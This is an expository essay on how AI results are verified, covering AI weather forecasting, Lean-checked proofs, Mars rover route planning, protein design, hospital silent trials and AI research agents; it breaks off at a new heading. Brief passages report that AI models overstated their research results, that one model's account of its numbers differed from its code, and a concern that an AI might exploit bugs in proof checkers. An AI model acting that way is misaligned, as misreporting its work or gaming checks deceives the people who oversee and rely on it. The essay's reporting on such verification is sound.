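ECMWF began with other organisations' AI models, running several as an experiment from 2023 and publishing many of their forecasts (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). By early 2026 it was running four: Pangu-Weather from Huawei, GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Aurora from Microsoft and FourCastNet from Nvidia. Each ran twice a day, starting from the same analyses as ECMWF's physical model.

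ECMWF began a trial of the AIFS in October 2023, running it four times a day with public forecasts, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The model became operational 16 months later, on 25 February 2025. By then it beat leading physical models on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, by up to 20 per cent. In its announcement, ECMWF gave no score that the AIFS had been required to reach, and explained "operational" as meaning that the forecasts were openly available and had round-the-clock support.

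That is a modest condition, but ECMWF was adding a forecast and kept running its physical model. The physical model used a 9-kilometre grid, and the AIFS a 28-kilometre one. On 1 July 2025 ECMWF added an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts, again beside the physical one. On 12 May 2026 it upgraded both kinds of model and stopped running the four outside models. ECMWF (2026) plans to upgrade the physical model again in the second quarter of 2027.

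### Three new systems in the United States

NOAA, the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, launched three AI systems on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The basic one imitates NOAA's physical model, the GFS. NOAA made it by fine-tuning a model from Google DeepMind (Wang, Cui and colleagues, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025).

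| System | What it produces | Comparison with the physical model | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGFS | One forecast | Comparable overall, with smaller errors in cyclone tracks at longer range | 0.3 per cent of the GFS |
| AIGEFS | 31 forecasts | Comparable or better | 9 per cent of the physical ensemble |
| HGEFS | AIGEFS and the physical ensemble combined | Better than either ensemble alone | Both ensembles |

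NOAA's evidence was preliminary. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) quotes "early results" in which the AI ensemble's forecasts stayed useful 18 to 24 hours longer than the physical ensemble's, while WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* quotes the agency describing their skill as only comparable. The computing figures also leave out the computing used for training, a NOAA scientist told TechSpot. The result for the combined system came from "initial testing", but it gives NOAA a practical reason to keep the physical ensemble, which the combined system needs to run.

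Ben Bouallègue and colleagues mention that by May 2026 Germany's weather service and Canada's environment department were also issuing forecasts from their own AI models.

### Record-breaking heat

An average over a whole year is a poor guide to forecasts on the rare days when they matter most, a concern Leonard Snellman also had about human forecasters in 1977. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of such days in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used ERA5 to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month at each point on a grid covering the land outside Antarctica. They then looked for values in 2020 that broke these records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave could set records at many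 neighbouring points.

Over the whole year, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than ECMWF's physical model at most ranges. But for record-breaking weather, the physical model had smaller errors than every AI model at nearly all ranges. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. The researchers concluded that weather services should keep running both kinds of model in parallel.

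Their main comparison looked only at cases where a record had occurred, so, as they acknowledged, it did not penalize a model for forecasting records far too often. They therefore added tests that counted false alarms, and the physical model still did better. Zhang then joined a second study with a less clear-cut result. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the study's rates work out as follows:

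| Model | Correctly forecast | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physical model | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

The physical model correctly forecast the most records, but about two-thirds of its forecasts of records were wrong. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that happened, the physical model generally came first. When they used a score that also penalises false alarms, the AI models did better at longer ranges. That score can count a false alarm three times as heavily as a similar miss, which would make it a poor choice for a health service that worries more about missed heatwaves than needless warnings. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about the extremes, except for Pangu-Weather's, which contained less. The models differed mainly in how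 readily they forecast extremes.

All the AI models in these two studies produce single forecasts, and most aim at the average outcome. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that it is unfair to compare such an average with one run of a physical model, and that ensembles should be compared with ensembles. They tested two AI ensembles from Google, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45 per cent of that year's heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physical ensemble. The figure was 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast and 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

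Much of that gap came from a fault that statisticians can correct. When Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physical ensemble using its errors from 2018 and 2019, its misses fell to between 9 and 16 per cent. But the adjusted ensemble predicted records too often. Records occurred only 72 per cent as often as its probabilities implied, compared with 97 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

The result also depended on which dataset the researchers treated as the true weather. ERA5 has 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the analyses behind ECMWF's daily forecasts have 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles did clearly better than the physical ensemble when the researchers scored them against the daily analyses, on which the developers had fine-tuned them. Against ERA5 the results were mixed. Readings from 5,778 weather stations gave a fairer test, and the AI ensembles did better there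 too, by a smaller margin. Between 50 and 52 per cent of the station records were above every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physical ensemble.

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have the same trouble with record-breaking weather, since they learn from the same data. They were wrong about heat in 2022, but Wessel and colleagues tested only that variable in that year, against a physical ensemble that ECMWF has since improved. The question remains open for cold and wind.

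### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A more direct way to test a model on unfamiliar weather is to leave some weather out of its training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which some of the same researchers trained versions of FourCastNet without the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). The resulting model could not forecast a category 5 storm. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there, apparently from what it had learned in other oceans.

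Learning from storms in other regions may also explain a well-known success. In April 2024 the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100-kilometre square. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and the AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres, while FuXi forecast less than 33. Sun and colleagues found that the training data contained storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. They did not retrain GraphCast or the AIFS without those storms, because of the cost, so this explanation is less certain than the one for cyclones. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the rain well.

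Pinnington and colleagues give another example, a snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 that the AIFS forecast accurately four days ahead. Such a storm comes about once in a hundred years there, and they took the forecast as a sign that the model had learned some atmospheric physics. The model may instead have learned about heavy snow from places where it is common.

Analyses on a coarse grid understate the strongest cyclone winds, so models trained on them do too. To address this, Google DeepMind trained a model called WeatherNext Cyclones on both analyses and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). For each test year, it trained the model only on data from earlier years. In 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared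 with 370 for ECMWF's physical ensemble. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a detailed American physical model built for hurricanes.

It also did better with storms that strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, which forecasters find especially hard to predict. The best result on the score that the National Meteorological Center used for heavy rain rose from just under 0.3 to 0.5.

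The US National Hurricane Center received the model's forecasts live from June 2025, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. That Atlantic season had 13 named storms, three of which reached category 5 (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*). Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AI models forecast the storms' tracks better than the corrected average of physical models that forecasters rely on most. They also beat the Center's official forecast at nearly every lead time. Thirteen storms are a small sample, but the result agrees with the worldwide scores for the previous two years.

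In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), a group outside Google, compared ensemble forecasts of 41 cyclones from 2025. WeatherNext 2 forecast position better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90 per cent of them. But its strongest winds were too weak, an old problem that remains in models without the extra training.

The 2026 Atlantic season ended on 30 November. The Hurricane Center published its scores for 2025 in March 2026, so complete scores for 2026 will probably not appear before spring 2027. They may cover fewer storms, since NOAA's *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season* (2026) gave a 55 per cent chance of a quieter than normal season.

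### Rain from a clear sky

In a physical model, equations connect the variables, so that rain, for example, falls from cloud formed by rising moist air. The AIFS has few such constraints, and ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* includes cases of rain without any cloud. The developers have built in some limits to rule out impossible values, such as negative rainfall or snowfall greater than total precipitation, but the model can still produce implausible ones.

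In 2025 users began to see the AIFS forecast rain day after day in the same few places, including the Fens in England and southern Mongolia, under high pressure and clear skies. The false rain was often only 1 or 2 millimetres a day but could reach 25. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, explains that the AIFS had learned that rain makes soil wet, but had also learned a false connection from soil moisture to rain. The fault became apparent when a new version of the physical model changed the soil moisture in the starting analyses.

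ECMWF retrained the AIFS, giving soil moisture a hundredth of its previous weight, and put the new version into operation on 31 July 2025. Much of the 16-month trial could not have exposed the fault, because soil moisture was a new variable in version 1.0.

Good forecast scores can hide other physical faults. In the 2025 version of AIFS, air near the top of the tropical atmosphere rose and sank too strongly. ECMWF corrected this in the May 2026 version, but the correction did not directly improve the forecast scores, so the scores alone would have given no reason to look for the fault.

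Cyclones are a more encouraging example. The strongest ones combine high winds with low pressure. WeatherNext 2's training scores each variable and each place separately, so nothing in it directly requires wind and pressure to be consistent. But after allowing for the model's weak winds, Chalumeau and colleagues found that the two varied together much as they do in ECMWF's analyses.

### Two forecasts from one analysis

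Agreement between the AIFS and ECMWF's physical model is weaker evidence than it looks because both start from the same analysis, which combines about 60 million observations with a short forecast from the physical model. If the analysis puts a developing storm in the wrong place, both forecasts begin with that error. The AIFS also learned from such analyses, so it may have learned the physical model's biases, especially where observations are scarce. Babbage's computers could likewise make the same errors when they worked from the same faulty tables.

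AI and physical models still make partly different mistakes. Alet and colleagues found that the errors of WeatherNext Cyclones were about as closely related to those of several physical models as the physical models' errors were to one another, and often less so. Adding the AI model to the Hurricane Center's average of physical models reduced the average's errors in position by 28 per cent and in wind speed by 6 per cent. Some of that gain came from adding a more accurate model, but the combination also improved wind speed forecasts at long range, where WeatherNext Cyclones alone was worse than the existing average.

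Comparing two AI models may be a weaker check than comparing an AI model with a physical one. Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because all three were trained on ERA5.

ECMWF saw how closely AI models depend on its physical model while preparing that model's May 2026 upgrade. For two months it ran the AI models from both the old and new versions' analyses. With the new version, the physical model's forecasts improved. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well as before, while GraphCast, Aurora and the AIFS got worse. Those three had been fine-tuned, which made them more accurate but also more sensitive to the analyses they started from.

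ECMWF prepared a new AIFS by adding five months of trial data from the upgraded system to its training. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this helped, but that errors in Arctic temperatures near the ground, measured against the analyses, were still up to 30 per cent larger than before. The upgrade had changed how the physical model treats snow on sea ice, and five months of data had not been enough for the AIFS to learn the difference. The increase in error was less evident when measured against observations.

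ECMWF is also developing an AI model that learns directly from past observations and starts its forecasts from new ones, without using an analysis. Pinnington reported in February 2026 that its forecasts were improving from one version to the next, though it was not yet in operation. Such a model would come closer to an independent check on the physical model, but a fault in a satellite that both rely on could still cause errors in both.

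## Checking AI results in mathematics, science and engineering, 2025–2026

The time and resources needed to check an AI result affect who can check it and how many results they can cover. Some results in mathematics take only minutes to check, even when people had been looking for them for decades. A weather service usually has to wait a day or more to learn whether a forecast was right. Other results require a powerful computer, a laboratory, or months of data from hospital patients.

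### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move every point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. (There is a version for every number of dimensions.) At each point, a number called the Jacobian determinant gives the factor by which the map stretches small volumes. Where the determinant isn't zero, points that are close together go to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then no two points, however far apart, can go to the same place.

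On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X, which gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The new coordinates are

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

To confirm the counterexample, a reader has to show that two different points go to the same place and that the determinant is constant. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term containing x or y vanishes. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The rest is fractions:

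| New coordinate | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 | −1/4 |
| Second | −3/2 + 3 × 1/4 × 13/2 − 3 × 9/4 × 1/2 = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 | 0 |
| Third | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 | 0 |

So both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) goes there too.

The determinant takes longer to check. Close to the origin, the map is nearly (z, y, 2x), which has a determinant of −2. To show that it is −2 everywhere, the reader differentiates each of the three expressions with respect to x, y and z, combines the nine results into the determinant, and expands it. Every term containing x, y or z cancels. This is tedious on paper but quick with a computer algebra program, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of Mathematica code that do it.

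The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He also explained why the example was so hard to find. A determinant of this kind could have had 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which had to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

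Readers could check the counterexample without trusting Fable, Anthropic or Alpöge, much as they could confirm ENIAC's corrections to Kraitchik's tables without trusting ENIAC. Other people published computer-checked versions on the day of the announcement. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) used the proof checker Isabelle, while other versions used Lean. An error in copying the formula would almost certainly make one of the two tests fail. The main remaining risk is overstating the result, since the conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

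### What a proof checker guarantees

Most theorems have no test this short. The evidence for them is a proof, and one bad step can invalidate it. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because there are so many steps, a computer normally does the checking.

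To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, somebody has to define "even", write the numbers as 2m and 2n, and show that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, a small program that makes the final decision, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or an earlier theorem. If the kernel works correctly, its acceptance guarantees that the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

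This is the strictest form of verification, but it applies only to the theorem as written in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write it in Lean for all natural numbers. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes this version false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody can prove it.

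A wrong statement that is easy to prove would be more dangerous. Suppose the author wrote that for every n ≥ 3 there are positive numbers a, b and c for which aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. Setting all three to 1 proves this, because 1ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 2 and 1ⁿ = 1. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but a reader who saw only the theorem's name and the word "verified" would think the intended theorem had been proved.

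In a milder case, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the sort of mistake Lean's kernel would catch.

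Usually an expert can read a Lean statement quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is good evidence against some errors. If the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would probably be false. But if an error added an extra group to the list, a theorem saying that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true.

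In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry to help people who can't read Lean. He named three things to confirm about a project: that Lean accepts the proofs and that nobody has slipped in extra axioms, both of which software can check, and that the formal statements mean the same as the informal ones.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI's October announcement included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models found the proof on 18 October and had formalized it in Lean a day later, and that the company published both versions on 26 October. Because OpenAI produced both, someone outside the company still had to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean was the conjecture. The Chinese site DoNews reports in *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?*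 (2026) that OpenAI arranged for outside teams to verify and explain the proofs of its three main discoveries, check what earlier work the proofs used, and decide how to release the material.

The best-documented review concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's model had proved that the theory exists in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Five experts examined the result: David Gross, who chaired the group, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They were well placed to judge the statement because Jaffe and Edward Witten had written *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the description of the prize problem, and Douglas had recently formalized a simpler quantum field theory in Lean.

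In its 3 November statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee said it was comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean proof with the informal version. The committee didn't try to recheck the logic by hand.

OpenAI had supplied a formal theorem as the test of its result. The committee said in its statement of 25 November that this theorem was "initially a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The members wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

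The statement doesn't describe the weakness, but Douglas's earlier project shows how one can arise. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that the free bosonic theory in four dimensions satisfies a standard list of axioms for a quantum field theory. Particles in a free theory don't interact. So if a test theorem required only that some theory satisfy those axioms, the free theory would be enough to prove it, and the proof would show nothing about the strong force. The gap in OpenAI's test was presumably subtler.

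The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the proof, a fault that proof checkers don't detect. The review ended about a month after the public announcement. The members withheld the proof during that time, and other researchers objected. On 25 November the committee released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed.

### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

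The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, without an accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 Lean files with no comments, and a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages that Alpöge chose not to publish. At one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years to read the 17 million lines of code.

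Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran most of the checks on the day of the release. He logged the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as they came in.

| Check | Error it could reveal | Finished on 20 November (Greenwich time) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Missing or broken code | 16:43 |
| List the axioms behind the theorems | An added assumption | By 22:05 |
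| Compare Lean's standard library with the official copy | An altered definition | By 22:05 |
| Send every file through Lean's kernel again | A step that bypassed the kernel | About 18:17 |
| Run the checker nanoda on the whole proof | A bug in Lean's kernel | 19:05 |
| Run the checker con-leche on the whole proof | A bug in Lean's kernel | 21:19 |
| Match the theorems against a separate file of statements | A theorem that only resembles the hypothesis | 21:19 |
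| Run the checker lean4lean on every file | A bug in Lean's kernel | About 21:55 |

Matching the statements was important because the code could have redefined a familiar name somewhere in its 17 million lines. Mathlib, Lean's standard library, already defined the Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists had examined that definition before this proof existed. Volunteers wrote a short file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two separate programs then confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem was identical to the one in the file. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof had no ready-made statement, which is probably one reason its review took weeks instead of a day.

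On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) stated "full confidence" in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The separate checkers read that file, which is plain data, so any malicious instructions in the original code could not have interfered with them.

Repeating the same check adds little, just as running a program twice doesn't reveal its mistakes. Using different checkers, such as nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself, adds more. Lean (2026) points out that when separate kernels disagree, they expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. But Knight and Leveson's students also wrote their programs separately, and many of them made mistakes at the same difficult points. Lean has difficult points too, and Breitner (2026),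 in *Riemann con leche*, mentions one kind of definition, the nested inductive type, that needs complicated bookkeeping and is therefore a likely place for bugs.

These worries grew during 2026 as AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. People wondered whether an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a valid proof. Breitner hadn't seen one try this unless someone had asked it to. His response was con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it will never accept a proof of a false statement. That proof assumes standard set theory, as most of mathematics does. This guarantee doesn't depend on different programmers making different mistakes.

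Some checks ran into problems without finding an error. lean4lean reached its time limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche couldn't handle one of the definitions and gave no verdict. Maier reports that Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported file on the morning of 22 November, although the communities' statement had already listed the kernel among the checkers that accepted the proof. The statement may have referred to someone else's run.

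A shorter proof soon made the question less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, put it through the full set of checks, and all six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

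Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, so Anthropic products were involved in both the proof and the checking. This does not matter here because the verdicts came from the checking programs rather than from Claude, and both men published their files so that others could repeat the runs without it. The memory required is a greater obstacle to repeating them. Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes for the full comparison. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a larger one.

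An error could still have passed if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, or if every checker had a fault that let through the same bad step. Both are very unlikely. A reader could more easily read too much into the result. The proof also covers what Alpöge calls the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Mathematicians also want to know why the theorem is true, which the checkers can't show. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with help from three AI models. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses, for which it cited the Lean code. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but added that the principles behind the institute's prize rules concern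 both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

On the day Alpöge released his code, someone else posted a 940-page human-written proof of the same hypothesis in ordinary mathematical prose. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. AI can evidently help check human proofs too, but someone still has to confirm that the problems it lists are real.

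### Driving on Mars

Engineers can test a route across Mars on a simulated rover first, although they can't use a kernel to establish that the route is safe. NASA reported in January 2026 that its Perseverance rover had completed two drives planned by AI, 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later. Human planners normally study the terrain and choose waypoints for the rover to follow, but for these drives Anthropic's Claude chose them using orbital images and data on the slope of the ground.

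Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. They used the simulation to check whether the commands suited the rover's software and to predict where the rover would end up. The rover drivers also reviewed the plan and, according to Anthropic, made only small changes. At one narrow passage they divided the route more finely, because ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly.

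The ground pictures were the most independent part of this check. If an orbital picture fails to show a patch of soft sand, Claude may choose a path across it, and a simulation based on the same picture will show the rover crossing safely. TRW's engineers had a related problem with Apollo: errors in their simulator made the fuel figures wrong in every run. Perseverance can also detect and avoid obstacles as it drives, which gives some protection against mistakes in the plan, but it detects rocks more easily than soft sand. Two successful drives are too few to show how often a bad plan would pass these checks.

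### Proteins in the laboratory

A simulation is less useful for a new protein, because existing programs predict only imperfectly whether it will attach to its target. Somebody has to make the protein and measure it, which typically takes weeks. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs found evidence of binding to five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the results don't measure GPT-6.2's ability alone.

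About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News, which was summarising a report in *Nature*. For a firing table, 11 per cent would be a disastrous success rate. Here it can be good enough, because the laboratory tests every design before anyone relies on it. If each design has an 11 per cent chance, independently of the others, a batch of 20 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one that works. (Real targets vary in difficulty, so some batches would do much worse.)

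A laboratory measurement of whether the protein sticks to its target is independent of the model in a way that another AI system's opinion would not be. But laboratory tests make errors too, and when few designs work, false positives make up a larger share of the reported successes. Suppose that 11 designs in 100 bind, and that the test passes all of them along with 2 per cent of the other 89. It would report about 13 successes, about two of them false. Repeating the measurement by another method would remove most of the false ones. Neither test would show whether the protein also sticks to things it should avoid, or whether it would be useful as a medicine.

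### When an AI system reports on its own research

Research on AI itself can also be expensive to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a better method of training AI systems. Researchers had recently found such a method, but the models had never seen it, so Epoch AI could score their work against the human result, much as Aberdeen used a sample run. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2 per cent.

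Both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were, but Epoch AI measured the improvement itself and so was not misled. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Many research results can't be checked by comparing a single number. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions that human researchers had already studied in unpublished work, so the agents couldn't simply have copied the answers. The agents did all the engineering. Those researchers then judged the resulting studies and rejected both. They were especially well qualified to spot a weak argument because they had just worked on the same question.

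The same closeness could make the authors too hard on an approach that differed from their own, or blind to an assumption they shared with the agents. Two studies are also far too few to estimate a failure rate. Still, the verdict fits Epoch AI's finding. In both cases the agents could carry out the work of research, but the problems were found only when people who already knew something about the answer examined the result. For most research, no such people are available, and finding reviewers who can judge a new question takes more time with each additional study.

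### Silent trials in hospitals

Checking a medical AI system means waiting to see what happens to patients. Hospitals can do this safely with a silent trial, in which the system makes predictions about real patients as they arrive but the doctors treating them don't see the predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what the patients turned out to have. This is parallel running with the extra precaution of hiding the new system's predictions, so they can't harm anyone if they're wrong or influence the diagnoses used to score the system.

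Kwong and colleagues (2022) described one in *The silent trial*. Doctors often find that an infant has a swollen kidney and need to know whether something is blocking the flow of urine, because a blockage may require surgery. The researchers had developed an AI model to predict this from ultrasound images. They measured its performance by the chance that it would give a higher risk score to a randomly chosen infant with a blockage than to a randomly chosen infant without one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

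| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| On the data from development | 0.90 |
| First silent trial | 0.50 |
| Two later silent trials, after corrections | 0.85 to 0.91 |

The model had done no better than chance on new patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages differed from those in the old data, the blockages were more often on a different side, and the images came in a different format. Repeating the test on the old data would not have revealed these differences. ECMWF had a similar surprise when a change in the soil moisture data made its AI model forecast rain from clear skies.

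The team that ran the trial had also developed the model, so the check was not independent in that sense. But the patients were new, and their doctors made the diagnoses without knowing the model's predictions. Such trials are slow mainly because the condition is often uncommon. If one patient in 20 has it and a clinic sees 20 patients a week, collecting 50 cases takes about a year.

A silent trial can miss errors that arise only when people use the system. Doctors might follow a wrong prediction without questioning it, or ignore a correct one after too many false alarms. To find this out, a hospital has to show the predictions to some of its doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors don't see them.

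## What the early practices suggest for trusting AI results in stages

Ballistics laboratories and weather services introduced electronic computers in steps, and hospitals can now do much the same with AI systems. But the early checks were meant for machines that followed instructions, and some of them work less well on a system that chooses its own method.

At Aberdeen in 1949, three hand-worked values were good evidence about a table of 5,000 entries because the machine would calculate every entry by the same instructions. An AI system asked for such a table may choose the method, write the program, run it and describe the result. It may also produce the next table differently, so a correct result on one problem is weaker evidence about the next.

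A computer in good order gave the same answer each time, including any mistakes in the method, so repeating a run could reveal only temporary faults. An AI system's answers can vary between runs, so repetition can also reveal some errors of method. If a system gets a certain problem wrong one time in five, a single run has an 80 per cent chance of missing the weakness, while ten runs have an 11 per cent chance. Repetition will not reveal an error that the system makes every time.

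ENIAC punched the numbers its accumulators held, but an AI model also describes its results, and the description can be wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The numbers the model said its solution used sometimes differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to matter. The automatic grader had marked these runs as cheating, but the model's account was so convincing that peralice at first thought the grader was faulty. A laboratory therefore has to compare the known answer with the actual output and ignore the model's summary.

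A laboratory can restore some of the conditions of early computing by asking the AI system for a program or a formal proof instead of an answer. A program normally does the same thing every time, and people can check it with sample runs or a second method, as they did in 1949. A proof checker can test every step of a formal proof. Where checking is this quick and complete, the laboratory can check every result and doesn't need to decide how far to trust the AI system. It needs a staged approach for work such as forecasts, data analysis and open-ended research, where checking is slow or incomplete.

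The surviving stories of early checks can't show how often the checks worked. People tell the story of Glenn's hand check partly because the flight went well, and nobody knows how many hand checks at Langley found a mistake or how many wrong figures passed unnoticed. The stories are better evidence of which errors a check can detect, because that depends on how the check works and not on which stories people kept. To estimate how often checks fail, a laboratory needs experiments that count every failure.

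### How often AI models make the same mistake

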